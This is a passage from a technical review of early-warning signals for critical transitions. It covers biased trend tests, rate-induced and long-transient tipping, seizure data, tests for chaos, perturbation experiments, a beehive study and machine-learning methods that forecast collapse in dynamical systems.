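Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. Births and deaths were random, but conditions stayed constant. They selected 266 runs that had collapsed by chance and cut each record just before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold. They measured trends in variance and autocorrelation with Kendall's τ. Many of the 266 showed much stronger upward trends than identical populations that had not collapsed.

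The trends come from the population's final move towards the threshold. A population that moves away from its equilibrium normally returns, so one that reaches the threshold must have had an unusual run of losses in quick succession. The low counts during this run are similar to each other and far from the mean, so they raise both the autocorrelation and the variance if they fill enough of the last window, even though recovery from disturbances has not slowed down.

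Boettiger and Hastings argue that predicting a collapse from such a trend would have been wrong at that moment, even though the population did collapse, because it was still more likely to return to equilibrium. An analyst could remove the excursion by cutting the record earlier, but does not know where the excursion begins, and the cut might also remove the real signal from a system that is approaching a saddle-node.

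Fitting a model of an approaching saddle-node worked better. The model has a parameter for the steady loss of stability, and its estimate did not differ from zero in any of the 266 runs. Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that this method is immune to the bias. Experiments with replicates avoid the bias because researchers can also count the systems that did not collapse.

The glacial average may have the same bias, because every period in it ends in a warming. If the analysis windows end close enough to each warming, the last excursion before it could account for part of the weak rise.

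### A basin that narrows

The squeezed basin in the section on population models became shallower as it narrowed. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) analyses a basin that keeps its depth as it narrows. The barrier to escape stays the same height, but the system escapes sooner because its dynamics are faster.

They proved that if the basin shrinks to 1/n of its width and the noise stays the same, the system escapes exactly as if time ran n² times faster. The table shows this for the model with attractors at −1 and 1, noise of strength 0.25 and a reading every 0.1 time units.

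| Width of the basin | Decay rate k | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Average wait for an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.016 | 0.82 | 13,200 |
| One half | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.45 | 3,300 |
| One quarter | 32 | 0.0010 | 0.04 | 830 |

The edge is eight standard deviations away in every row, so a single excursion is no more likely to reach it in a narrow basin than in a wide one. But when the width falls to a quarter, the system makes 16 times as many excursions per unit of time.

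Titus and colleagues illustrate the effect with a population that loses territory to a competitor. In 5,000 runs, the variance and autocorrelation of the surviving populations fell by more than half, yet no population lasted beyond 871 time units. In this model the basin also becomes shallower as the territory shrinks, so narrowing causes only part of the extra risk.

A fall in the indicators is no more reliable as a general warning than a rise. Titus and colleagues point out that a fall would be a false alarm if the basin became deeper as it narrowed. If a basin narrows while its floor flattens, the two effects can cancel and leave the indicators unchanged. They suggest that this cancellation might explain some shifts without prior slowing, including the glacial warmings, but they did not test the idea on the ice-core data.

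### Change that is too fast to follow

If somebody pulls the tray sideways, the marble rides up the side of the dent. A slow pull only moves it a little away from the bottom, but a fast one takes the dent out from under it, although the dent has not changed shape. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, define rate-induced tipping as a system's failure to keep up with a continuously changing attractor. One of their examples is

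dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where μ is a positive constant and the condition λ increases at a steady rate r. For any fixed λ, the attractor is −λ − √μ, the edge of its basin is −λ + √μ, and the decay rate is 2√μ. As λ increases, both points move at speed r and stay the same distance apart, so there is no bifurcation at any value of λ.

To see whether the system keeps up, measure its position relative to the moving basin, y = x + λ. Then

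dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

If r is less than μ, the system can settle at y = −√(μ − r), slightly behind the attractor, and disturbances decay at the rate 2√(μ − r). This state disappears at r = μ, and at any faster rate the system cannot keep up with the attractor.

The indicators therefore depend on how the rate of change, r, varies over time. With μ = 1 and r constant at 0.5, the decay rate stays at 1.41, so both indicators are flat. If r rises gradually to 0.9 and then 0.99, the decay rate drops to 0.63 and then 0.20, and both indicators rise as they would before a saddle-node bifurcation. If r suddenly jumps from 0.5 to 1.1, the decay rate does not fall before the jump, and the system runs away within about nine time units. Two readings per time unit would give fewer than 20 readings in that period, too few for even one of the usual analysis windows.

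A short burst of change can have the same effect. With μ = 1, the edge of the basin is 2 units from the attractor. If λ suddenly increases by more than 2, a system that was at rest ends up outside the new basin, although it could have followed the same increase at any rate below 1. An observer who compared only the conditions before and after would find the system equally stable in both.

Chaotic and periodic systems have no single critical rate of change. Hastings and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on both the rate and where the system is on its attractor when the change comes, so the same change may tip one copy of a system but not another. Noise can also lower the critical rate.

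Some apparent tipping is a fast response to a fast external change. Boettiger and colleagues cite work suggesting that apparent regime shifts in Pacific krill may only reflect the animals' close link to ocean conditions driven by El Niño. If so, explaining the shifts requires neither a bifurcation nor a second stable state, and the krill record alone could not show that the change in ocean conditions was coming.

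### A threshold crossed long ago

A system can also shift when nothing has changed recently. Hastings and colleagues call this long-transient tipping. The system seems settled for a long time because it is passing slowly through a region that contains no attractor.

This can happen just beyond a saddle-node bifurcation, where the system moves slowly past the remnant of the lost attractor, called a ghost. The same slow passage lengthens the period of some cycles. In the equation dx/dt = m − x², it takes about 314 time units at m = −0.0001. If the system crossed the bifurcation before monitoring began, the observer sees a slow drift and then a collapse under constant conditions.

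The indicators behave differently here than during the transient chaos after a crisis, when the variance stays normal. For almost nine tenths of the passage, small disturbances grow or shrink at a rate below 0.1. With very weak noise and two readings per time unit, the autocorrelation is therefore already close to 1 and can hardly rise, so a trend test may find nothing. Comparing the autocorrelation with a record from before the crossing would show how unusual the high value is.

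*Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* describes such a passage in a model of a human population that depends on natural resources and biodiversity. Just past the point where the sustainable equilibrium disappears, all three can appear stable for a long time and then decline rapidly, so looking for a recent cause would be misleading.

Long transients can also occur without the loss of an attractor. Boettiger and colleagues cite a 1998 model by Hastings in which the larvae of a shore-dwelling species drift along a coastline. The model takes thousands of years to settle, and before then it can switch between regular cycles and chaos within a few years. An ecologist with a few decades of data would mistake such a switch for a regime shift.

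When a system changes slowly after crossing its threshold, there is still time to act. Hastings and colleagues point to coral reefs, which relatively quick action could rescue if they have not yet changed much.

### No slowing before epileptic seizures

Epileptic seizures show how many explanations can remain open when a record contains no warning signal. Researchers had repeatedly described seizures as critical transitions preceded by slowing. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) tested this in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, using 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 people with drug-resistant epilepsy. The recordings covered 105 seizures and about 1,650 brain sites.

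The team calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds. For each place, they measured how well these values separated the four hours before a seizure from the rest of the recording, leaving out the first hour after each seizure began. They shuffled the intervals between seizures to create 19 sets of false seizure times for each person, and counted a result as significant only if the real times gave better separation than all 19 false sets. Shorter periods before the seizures, down to half an hour, gave similar results.

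About one recording site in seven passed this test, and at most of those the indicators pointed to faster recovery, not slower. About one in twenty would pass by chance, but neighbouring sites in one brain are not independent, so the excess is hard to interpret. After further checks, slowing remained in only two or three people, at 1 to 2% of their sites. Both indicators also varied strongly with the time of day, which could hide a weaker signal or imitate one.

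This evidence is much stronger than a few selected examples because it covers 105 seizures and includes a comparison with false seizure times. It counts against slowing that builds up over half an hour to four hours and shows clearly in the voltage at individual electrodes. A hidden saddle-node remains possible, because the weakening pattern might involve a whole network and contribute little at any one electrode. The team also kept only fluctuations between 1 and 45 cycles per second, so they could have missed slowing that appeared only in fluctuations lasting several seconds.

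Wilkat and colleagues name noise-induced and rate-induced tipping as alternatives, since neither requires a loss of stability beforehand. A crisis of a chaotic attractor would also fit the flat indicators. But a chance escape under constant conditions is unlikely to be the whole explanation because, as the team note, decades of research with other methods have identified predictors of imminent seizures. If those predictors are real, something in the brain changes beforehand, even though variance and autocorrelation at single electrodes do not reliably show it.

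## How to tell in advance which kind of transition is possible

Wilkat and colleagues had little data beyond voltage recordings, so the seizures they studied were consistent with several kinds of transition. Observers of other systems often know more about how the system moves, what rules govern it and what other states lie nearby, and some can test how it responds to a disturbance. The table lists questions that use this knowledge, roughly in order of effort.

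| Question | Data needed | What a yes makes possible | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the present motion chaotic? | At least 30 evenly spaced readings, preferably hundreds | A crisis | Noise can look like chaos, and short records can hide it |
| Does the system move in generations, or have hard switches? | Its life cycle or design | A jump over a threshold in one step; a border collision | A steep but smooth response looks like a switch |
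| Is a cycle's period lengthening? | The timing of many laps | A collision with a saddle, or a stop on the cycle itself | Anything that slows the whole system also lengthens the period |
| Are there patches of another state with moving edges? | Repeated maps | An invading front | Slow edges seem to stand still |
| Does recovery from a small push take longer than it used to? | Repeated pushes, with undisturbed controls | A bifurcation preceded by slowing | The push may miss the weakening direction or be too large |

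A yes does not mean that a transition is near. It helps the observer choose what to watch, since different bifurcations have different precursors.

### Rest, cycle or chaos

A crisis can only happen to an attractor that is already chaotic. A population at rest would have to pass through other bifurcations first.

If there is little noise, plotting each reading against the next may show whether the fluctuations are chaotic or random. Readings from the logistic map at r = 4 have a lag-1 autocorrelation of zero, just like pure noise, but the plotted points lie on a parabola instead of forming a shapeless cloud. When several variables interact, the analyst has to use several earlier readings to predict the next.

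The usual measure of chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. One logistic path runs 0.3, 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088. The absolute slopes of the rule at these values are 1.6, 2.7, 0.3, 4.0, 3.8 and 3.3. Their product is about 65, so a small difference grows by an average factor of about 2.0 per step, the sixth root of 65. The exponent is the logarithm of this factor, about 0.7, and a positive value indicates chaos. With real data the rule is unknown, so the Jacobian method estimates the slopes by fitting linear equations to similar stretches of the record.

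The "direct" method finds two similar states in the record and measures how quickly the states that follow them diverge, but noise also makes them diverge. Suppose a system halves every deviation at each step and receives random pushes of size 0.01. Two states that are 0.001 apart will typically be about 0.014 apart one step later, although the system is not chaotic. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos* warns that noise can be mistaken for chaos in this way, and adds that most tests for chaos assume constant conditions. Estimating the Lyapunov exponent precisely requires 10,000 readings or more, but determining its sign requires fewer.

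A third approach is to fit a population model and calculate the exponent from it. The result depends heavily on the model chosen, as *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* points out.

Even a well-controlled experiment can fail to show whether a system is chaotic. *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* describes cultures of single-celled flagellates kept in flow-through vessels without bacteria or outside disturbance. The Lyapunov exponent was positive in two experiments and near zero in a third, which suggests a regular cycle. In a fourth, the researchers could not determine it reliably.

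*Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022), the largest recent survey of wild populations, tried six tests for chaos on simulated records of realistic length and noise, then applied the best three to 172 population records with 30 to 197 readings each. The Jacobian method, the most reliable of the three, classified 34% of the records as chaotic. The share was about 80% for plankton, 43% for insects, 29% for bony fish, and below 20% for birds and mammals, though nearly all the plankton records came from a single location. When the method could use only one earlier reading for each prediction, the overall share fell to 10%, which probably explains why earlier surveys found so little chaos.

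In the simulations, the Jacobian method missed 29% of the chaotic records and wrongly classified 4% of the others as chaotic. If these error rates hold for wild populations, about 45% of the 172 populations are chaotic, including one in five of those the method classified as not chaotic. Short records make misses more likely. When the chaotic records were cut to their last 30 readings, 42% no longer counted as chaotic. Thirty years of counts with no sign of chaos are therefore weak evidence against a crisis, especially for insects or plankton.

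### Steps, switches, rhythms and edges

A population that breeds once a year can overshoot and then crash below the density it needs to survive. The margin between its deepest crash and that threshold shows how close it is to collapse. In Schreiber's model of prey under predation, the margin shrinks as predation falls, from 0.26 at an intensity of 14 to 0.10 at 12. Extending a straight line through these two values would predict the crisis at about 10.8, slightly early, since it occurs at 10.29. But the observer must know both the threshold and the deepest possible crash, and a short record may contain neither.

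A similar calculation is possible for hard switches. In the map with a kink from the section on bifurcations, the resting state is 0.2 from the kink when m = −0.1 and 0.1 from it when m = −0.05. The variance stays the same, but the average approaches the kink linearly as m increases and reaches it at m = 0. Engineers usually know the voltage at which a circuit switches, but ecologists rarely know where a comparable threshold lies or whether it is sharp.

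Timing the parts of each lap of a cycle, as well as the whole lap, helps distinguish an approach to a saddle from a general slowdown. Near a saddle, the system pauses longer and longer at one point of the cycle while the rest of the lap takes about as long as before. If colder water slows every process in a lake, all parts of the lap lengthen together. A cycle that follows the seasons may keep a period of exactly one year even if its stability changes, so its period doesn't help.

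Patches of a different state within a system can be the plainest sign that it may tip. In kelp forests, sea urchins sometimes graze small areas bare, and Hastings and colleagues describe these "incipient barrens" as a clear indication that the forest is likely to tip. In experiments, removing urchins and helping their predators has brought kelp back.

To learn whether a patch is growing, the observer needs at least two maps with fine enough resolution. In the front model described two sections earlier, bare ground advances at a speed of 0.14 when the threshold a is 0.6. The edge therefore takes about 70 time units to cross a map square 10 units wide, so two maps made 20 time units apart would probably show no movement.

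A system can also visit the other state briefly before it moves there for good. Boettiger and colleagues call this flickering and suggest it as a signal for many kinds of transition. It produces high variance and two separate peaks in the distribution of readings. Flickering proves that the system can reach the other state, but it also occurs in systems that switch by chance under constant conditions.

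### A deliberate push

The strongest test is to push the system slightly and measure how long it takes to recover. The observer then knows when the disturbance began and does not have to rely on natural disturbances that happen to act in the right direction.

A laser experiment shows that tests for critical slowing down can work well, but can fail if they disturb the wrong variable. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, studied a laser that turns on through a transcritical bifurcation when its pump power A, in units of the threshold power, exceeds 1. Below the threshold, a disturbance of the light field decays at the rate 1 − A, which falls to zero as A approaches 1. A disturbance of the number of excited atoms decays at a constant rate, even close to the threshold. An earlier attempt by members of the team to measure the slowing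 failed because they disturbed the pump power, which affects only the excited atoms below the threshold.

This time they disturbed the light directly, with kicks that briefly changed how much of it the laser cavity lost. Single responses varied a lot, so they averaged over 100 kicks. With kicks lasting one millionth of a second, the response took longest at the threshold, as theory predicts. But the laser did not respond at all well below the threshold, so these kicks gave no advance warning.

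Kicks of 2.5 microseconds did give a warning. The response lengthened as A rose towards 1, but it peaked at A = 0.98 and then shortened abruptly. Beyond that point, the longer kick lowered the threshold for long enough to switch the laser on, so the team was timing the resulting flash instead of a recovery. An observer could have mistaken the shorter response for a return to safety just before the transition.

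When the team raised the pump power steadily, the response was slowest after the power had passed the threshold, and this delay grew with the speed of the change. The predicted point of slowest response was A = 1.016 for the slowest of three ramps and 1.064 for the fastest, and the measurements agreed in part. When the team lowered the power instead, the response was slowest at the threshold. A push test can therefore fail as a warning if conditions change too fast, even when the response does slow.

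Pushing the system to test it could also cause the transition. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions…*, points out that we may not know in advance how small a push must be to count as "small". In the saddle-node example of the first section, the edge of the basin lies 2√m from the resting state. A push of 0.1 is harmless at m = 1, where the edge is 2 away, but is enough to reach the edge at m = 0.0025. A yearly test of constant size could thus be safe for decades and then cause the collapse.

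In a chaotic system, the push must also take the system off its attractor, because only the return from outside slows down before a crisis. Measuring that return takes many repeats. Suppose the measured variable has a variance of 1/8, as the logistic map does at r = 4, and the push shifts its average by 0.05. The experimenter needs 400 pushed runs and 400 undisturbed ones to bring the standard error of this shift down to half its size. Following the shift until it has halved, with the same relative precision, takes 1,600 of each, which is feasible with a laser or a computer model but hardly with a lake.

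In a landscape, the matching experiment is to clear a plot and see whether it grows over again. The plot's radius has to exceed the critical radius, which is about 7 in the front model at a = 0.6. A plot with a radius of 5 would grow over even though a bare patch with a radius well above 7 would spread.

### Comparing a deteriorating and a stable model

Most observers cannot perturb their system and have only one record of it. They usually look for a rising trend in variance or autocorrelation. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings explain that the standard significance test for such a trend is unreliable because it assumes independent values. The values are calculated over overlapping windows that share most of their readings, so almost any long record gives a "significant" trend.

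They propose fitting two models to the record instead. In the stable model, the system fluctuates around a resting state with a constant decay rate k. In the deteriorating model, the system approaches a saddle-node bifurcation, so k = 2√m, where m falls at a steady rate estimated from the data. The analyst then compares the two models' likelihoods, meaning the probability of the observed record under each.

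For example, suppose a reading lies 0.030 above the resting state and the next, half a time unit later, lies 0.027 above it. With the noise of the first section's example and k = 1, the expected second reading is 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.011. With k = 0.2, it is 0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.013. The pair is about 13% more likely under the slower recovery, which is very weak evidence by itself. But the analyst multiplies these likelihood ratios over the whole record, and hundreds of pairs together can clearly favour one value of k.

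The deteriorating model includes the stable one as the case where m does not fall, so it always fits at least as well. To find out how large a difference in fit is meaningful, Boettiger and Hastings simulate 500 records from each fitted model and refit both models to every record. This gives one set of scores for stable systems and another for deteriorating ones, from which the analyst can calculate how often any alarm threshold would raise a false alarm and how often it would miss a real decline.

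A receiver-operating curve plots the share of real transitions detected against the share of stable systems that set off the alarm, at every threshold. The area under this curve is the score used for the beehives in the first section. Suppose the warning scores of systems that transition and systems that stay stable follow bell curves of equal width, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart. The area is then 0.86 out of 1.

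| Alarm threshold | False alarms among stable systems | Transitions detected | Share of alarms that are right, if 2% of systems are deteriorating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 44% | 15% |
| Medium | 20% | 74% | 7% |
| Lenient | 40% | 89% | 4% |

The last column shows why Lehnertz warns that the area can mislead when transitions are rare. Even at the strict threshold, most alarms are false and more than half of the transitions go undetected. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on costs. If an alarm is right 15% of the time and action always prevents the collapse, acting on it is worthwhile when preventing a collapse saves more than about 6.5 times what the action costs.

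According to Boettiger and colleagues, likelihood comparison detected deterioration better than trends did on several real and simulated data sets. However, it always ranks one of the two models above the other, even if both are wrong. Boettiger and Hastings acknowledge that the method does not cover silent transitions, but suggest that a poor fit of both models could reveal one.

A stable model fits the logistic map at r = 4 poorly. The map's readings have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 1/8 and no autocorrelation, so the fitted model produces normally distributed noise with those properties. About 16% of the simulated values lie below 0 or above 1, where the real record has none. An analyst who compared only the likelihoods would report a stable system, but could catch the mistake by plotting simulated records next to the real one.

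### What a flat indicator is worth

Suppose that the analyst finds no trend. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a silent transition was in the first place.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 lakes, 200 will shift within ten years. The indicator rises before 80% of the shifts that follow slowing. It also rises by chance in 10% of all other lakes, including those that will shift without slowing first. Without any measurement, each lake has a 20% risk of shifting.

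| Share of shifts that are silent | 5% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes with a flat indicator | 767 | 830 | 886 |
| Of these, lakes that will shift | 47 | 110 | 166 |
| Risk for a lake with a flat indicator | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| The same risk if the indicator never missed slowing | 1% | 11% | 18% |

A flat indicator lowers the estimated risk of a shift by more than two thirds if shifts without warning are rare, and a better instrument would lower it further. But when nine in ten shifts come without warning, a flat reading barely changes the estimate, and even a perfect instrument would hardly help.

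The answers to the earlier questions can change which column a system belongs in. A lake that nutrients are slowly pushing towards a well-studied saddle-node bifurcation belongs near the left, while a chaotic insect population that breeds once a year and needs a minimum density belongs further right. These placements are judgements, because nobody has counted how often shifts in nature happen without early-warning signals, and two careful analysts could choose different columns for the same lake.

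### A test on beehives

In their November 2026 honeybee study, Proverbio and colleagues examined three requirements separately: that a colony can undergo a transition preceded by slowing, that realistic data can reveal the slowing, and that the signal distinguishes colonies that will collapse from those that will survive. As the first section described, their models could undergo such a transition, but simulated one-year records were too short to reveal the slowing.

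For the third, they used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes from August to November 2018 in two groups of five hives, 4 kilometres apart. Beekeepers treated one group against mites and left the other infested. The main text counts all five infested colonies as lost, but according to the methods section, one survived. All five treated colonies survived.

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives, which explains their poor scores in the first section. Someone who looked only at the infested hives might have reported that these indicators worked. The best-scoring indicator, a fall in average temperature, is unrelated to critical slowing down.

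The team also calculated when an alarm based on this decline would have gone off, using the threshold that gave the best trade-off on the same ten hives. With daily averages, the alarm went off in only two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived. With the 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten, with a median date of 20 September in the infested hives and 23 September in the treated ones. Proverbio and colleagues see some value in the timing, because alarms in healthy hives tended to come closer to each hive's autumn drop in temperature. But the difference is small. The dates they list give a median lead, with the 20-minute readings, of 23 days in infested hives and 19 in treated ones.

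Several problems besides the loose link between temperature and colony strength made the indicators less reliable. The fluctuations were already strongly correlated from one reading to the next, so autocorrelation could not rise much further. Some jumps in variance and autocorrelation coincided with work on the sensors. The mite infestation may also have worsened too fast for critical slowing down to develop.

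Proverbio and colleagues conclude that a system's dynamics can contain warning signals that are not useful predictors. Ten hives in one season are too few to show that this holds for bees in general. Infestation and collapse also nearly coincided, so the data cannot separate the effects of mites on temperature from those of approaching collapse. The false alarms are still hard to dismiss, because the threshold was tuned on the same hives and should have performed better on them than on new ones.

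### The dispute over generic indicators

Boettiger and colleagues take the strict view that an analyst must establish the mechanism before using slowing as a warning, mainly because the same trend can be a bad sign in one system and a good sign in another. They suggest establishing the mechanism by experiment, by keeping to well-studied types of system such as lakes overloaded with nutrients, or by fitting simple models to past shifts. The last option requires comparing enough rival models, or the saddle-node model will be chosen only because too few alternatives were tested.

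This advice is sound for predicting a collapse, but it is hard to apply. Experiments are impractical in most natural systems, as Boettiger and colleagues acknowledge, and many threatened ecosystems have no recorded shift to learn from. Requiring proof of a mechanism could mean that nobody monitors these ecosystems at all.

The other position is that variance and autocorrelation are still worth monitoring as measures of resilience. Simulations by Kéfi and colleagues support this, since slowing came with greater sensitivity to disturbance even where no collapse followed. On this view, a rising indicator in a hive that survives may reflect a real weakening of the colony rather than a false alarm. Proverbio and colleagues rejected this reading for their hives because every colony becomes more fragile towards winter, and the indicators don't measure how fragile it is or how much time is left.

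That objection is weaker when a manager can compare many similar sites in the same season. If twenty lakes have the same climate and one of them recovers more and more slowly, it makes sense to inspect that lake first, whatever the mechanism, because an inspection is cheap and a mistake does little harm.

Resilience monitoring is harder to justify when the indicators are flat or falling. "Resilience" can mean how fast a system recovers from small disturbances or how large a disturbance it can survive, and variance and autocorrelation reflect only the first. In the squeezed basin from the section on population models, recovery becomes faster while the distance to the basin's edge shrinks, so resilience monitoring would show an improvement. A rising indicator is a reason to look more closely even if the mechanism is unknown, but we need to know the mechanism before treating a flat or falling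 one as a sign of safety.

If a shift would happen purely by chance, no early-warning signal precedes it. Boettiger and colleagues suggest that managers of such systems plan for the possibility of a shift, or act to make one less likely over the long run.

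## Machine-learning methods that forecast a crisis or name the coming bifurcation

Boettiger and Hastings propose comparing a stable model with a deteriorating one, but an analyst has to choose both equations in advance, and neither describes a chaotic attractor. Machine learning can avoid this choice. An analyst can train a network to imitate the system and then run it under future conditions, or train a network on thousands of simulated bifurcations and use it to classify a new record. A more recent method measures how well a simple linear rule still describes the system.

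### Learning the rule of motion

Observing how a chaotic system moves, and how its motion changes with a parameter, is sometimes enough to calculate the threshold for a crisis, even if the system shows no critical slowing down beforehand.

Suppose that an analyst has noise-free records from the logistic map at r = 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 but doesn't know the rule behind them. The analyst assumes that each value x leads to

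(a + br)x + (c + dr)x²

and finds the four numbers by regression. The result is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = −1, which is the logistic map. At r = 4.01 this rule makes a path escape after about 31 steps on average, although none of the records contains an escape.

Records from r = 3.9 alone fit both the logistic map and a rule with a = 3.9, c = −3.9 and b = d = 0 equally well. The second rule does not depend on r and has no crisis. The analyst needs records from at least two values of r to tell the two rules apart.

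Measurement errors also affect the predicted threshold more when it is further from the data. The crisis occurs when the peak of the map, r/4, reaches 1, at r = 4. If the analyst measures the peak at r = 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 with a typical error of 0.001 and extends a straight line, the predicted threshold will typically be off by 0.006. With records from r = 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, it will typically be off by 0.009.

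### A reservoir computer with the parameter as an input

For most systems, nobody can guess a formula with four unknowns. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, replaced the formula with a reservoir computer, a network of up to about 1,000 nodes with random connections. Each node holds a number, and at every step the whole list of numbers, R, changes according to

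new R = (1 − α)R + α·tanh(A·R + W·u + B·(p + p₀))

where u is the measured state of the system and p is the parameter. The random tables A, W and B set how strongly the nodes respond to each other, to the state and to the parameter. The function tanh keeps each response between −1 and 1, α sets how quickly the nodes change, and p₀ is a constant. The forecast of the next state is a weighted sum of the node values. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum, by linear regression, so it takes about a second.

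Kong and colleagues trained each reservoir on records from three parameter values at which the system was still on its chaotic attractor. They checked that it could follow the true path for a while and then stay on the attractor indefinitely. To make a forecast, they set the parameter p to a later value and ran the reservoir with each output fed back as the next input. If its path collapsed, that value lay beyond the predicted crisis. They repeated this for a series of values to locate each reservoir's threshold, then averaged the thresholds from hundreds of random reservoirs.

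Kong and colleagues tested the method on three systems. The first was a three-species food chain in which the top predator dies out after a boundary crisis as the resource's carrying capacity K increases. The second was the Ikeda map, which models light pulses in an optical cavity, with the input strength μ as the parameter. The third was a model of voltage collapse in a power grid. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested reservoirs on the same three systems and also tried Transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

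| | Food chain, K | Ikeda map, μ | Power grid, load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training values | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 2.98968, 2.98973, 2.98978 |
| True threshold | 0.99976 | 1.0027 | 2.98983 |
| Reservoirs of Kong and colleagues | 0.9997 ± 0.0004 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | |
| Reservoirs of Zhai and colleagues | 0.99986 | 1.0073 | 2.98983 |
| Transformers of Zhai and colleagues | 1.150, in 38% of runs | No collapse | 3.026, in almost no runs |

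The reservoirs located all three crises from records that showed only normal behaviour, but they did not have to extrapolate far. In each system, the gap between the last training value and the threshold is only about half the range of the training values. Kong and colleagues report that errors generally grow when the training values are further from the threshold.

The reservoirs also predicted how long the old chaos lasts after the crisis. In the food chain, at 0.0002 beyond the critical value, the average lifetime was 1,350 time units in the reservoirs and 1,330 in the equations. As the section on crises explained, a system past its threshold can look normal until it collapses. A reservoir set to the present parameter value can show whether the present motion will last. However, a single reservoir is not precise enough for this close to the crisis, because the uncertainty in the predicted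 threshold is 0.0004, twice the distance at which the team measured the lifetimes.

The trained network works because it reproduces the geometry of the crisis. Kong and colleagues plotted each low point of the predator's density against the next. Beyond the crisis, this plot has a gap through which the path escapes, like the gap at the top of the logistic parabola. The reservoir's plot has the same gap. *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (2025) found similar agreement for boundary and merging crises, and traced it to the resting states and return maps of the trained network.

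### Good short-term forecasts can miss the crisis

Zhai and colleagues' Transformers forecast the chaotic motion well at the parameter values used for training, but at later values they usually kept oscillating instead of collapsing. The runs that did collapse did so far too late. In the food chain, the predicted threshold was 16 times as far from the last training value as the true one. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a Transformer learns which value tends to follow a recent stretch of the record, whereas a reservoir has a changing internal state that can lose its attractor as the real system does. They present this explanation as heuristic and leave open whether larger or differently designed Transformers would succeed.

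Reservoirs can fail in the same way. Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, found that a reservoir tuned only for short-term accuracy continued a regular cycle after the true system had become chaotic. They got better results when they also required the reservoir's long-run distribution of states to match the record. Accurate prediction of the next few readings is therefore not enough reason to trust the same network's forecast of a crisis.

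### Forecasting without knowing the parameter

Patel and Ott also removed the need to know the parameter. They gave the reservoir a signal that increased steadily with time and trained it on a single record made while conditions were changing. The network had to learn from the record how the motion was changing and extrapolate that change.

In the first test, the parameter ρ of the Lorenz equations rose from about 154 to 162 during the record, while the system followed a regular cycle. Near ρ = 166 the cycle gives way to chaos over a much larger region. The reservoir predicted this change and the chaos that followed, but somewhat too late. Again the threshold lay beyond the recorded values of ρ by about half the range they covered.

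In a second test, ρ rose only from 165.5 to 165.6 during the record, so the distance to the threshold was four times the range covered. The reservoir wrongly predicted that the cycle would continue. When Patel and Ott added random noise to the equations, the same short range was enough to predict the transition. They attribute this to the noise pushing the system off its cycle, so that the record also showed how the system moved nearby. Noise helped for a similar reason in the three-box example, where it made the slow return to the attractor visible.

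They also tested the interior crisis of the Ikeda map. Noise caused occasional large bursts before the threshold, and the reservoir predicted how these would become more common after it. When the noise was too weak to cause bursts in the training record, the forecasts were unreliable. The successful forecast therefore depended on a training record that already contained a few visits to the region into which the attractor would expand.

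All these tests used simulated records of every variable. According to Zhai and colleagues, a reservoir needs about 1,000 to 10,000 readings. For the continuous-time systems, with some 50 readings per oscillation, that means 20 to 200 oscillations. The wild population records in the survey of chaos had 30 to 197 readings each. Hastings and colleagues also say that many warning methods need longer and better records than ecologists have. Reservoirs are therefore more realistic for laboratory circuits or lasers than for fish stocks.

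### Learning what a bifurcation looks like

A classifier does not need training data from the system it is applied to. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Bury, Sujith and colleagues generated random equations, used software to find their bifurcations, and simulated noisy records of systems approaching them. They then trained a network to classify each record as approaching a saddle-node, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, or none. The method relies on systems near the same type of bifurcation behaving alike, whatever they are made of. They reported that the network was more sensitive and gave fewer false alarms than the usual indicators.

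In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023), Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues extended the method to systems that advance in steps. Their classes were period-doubling, Neimark–Sacker, saddle-node, transcritical, pitchfork and no bifurcation. For each class they simulated 10,000 records of up to 500 readings. They trained one network on middle portions of the records and another on the final portions, then averaged the two networks' predictions in later tests.

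The F1 score is 1 only if a classifier finds every member of a class and puts nothing else in it. On simulated records held back from training, the network trained on final portions scored 0.85 for naming the class and 0.97 for the simpler task of predicting whether any bifurcation was coming. The other network, which used earlier data, scored 0.66 and 0.79. Both often confused the transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations, which have identical linear terms.

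The classifier also outperformed variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in five models from ecology, economics and physiology. One advantage is that it can recognise combinations of changes, such as the rising variance and falling autocorrelation before a period-doubling.

The team then tested the classifier on recordings from clusters of chick heart cells. After treatment with a drug, the intervals between beats in some clusters began to alternate between long and short, which is a period-doubling. The classifier named the right bifurcation in 16 of 23 such records, while random guessing among the five bifurcations would get about five right. It was only slightly better than variance at detecting that a bifurcation was coming.

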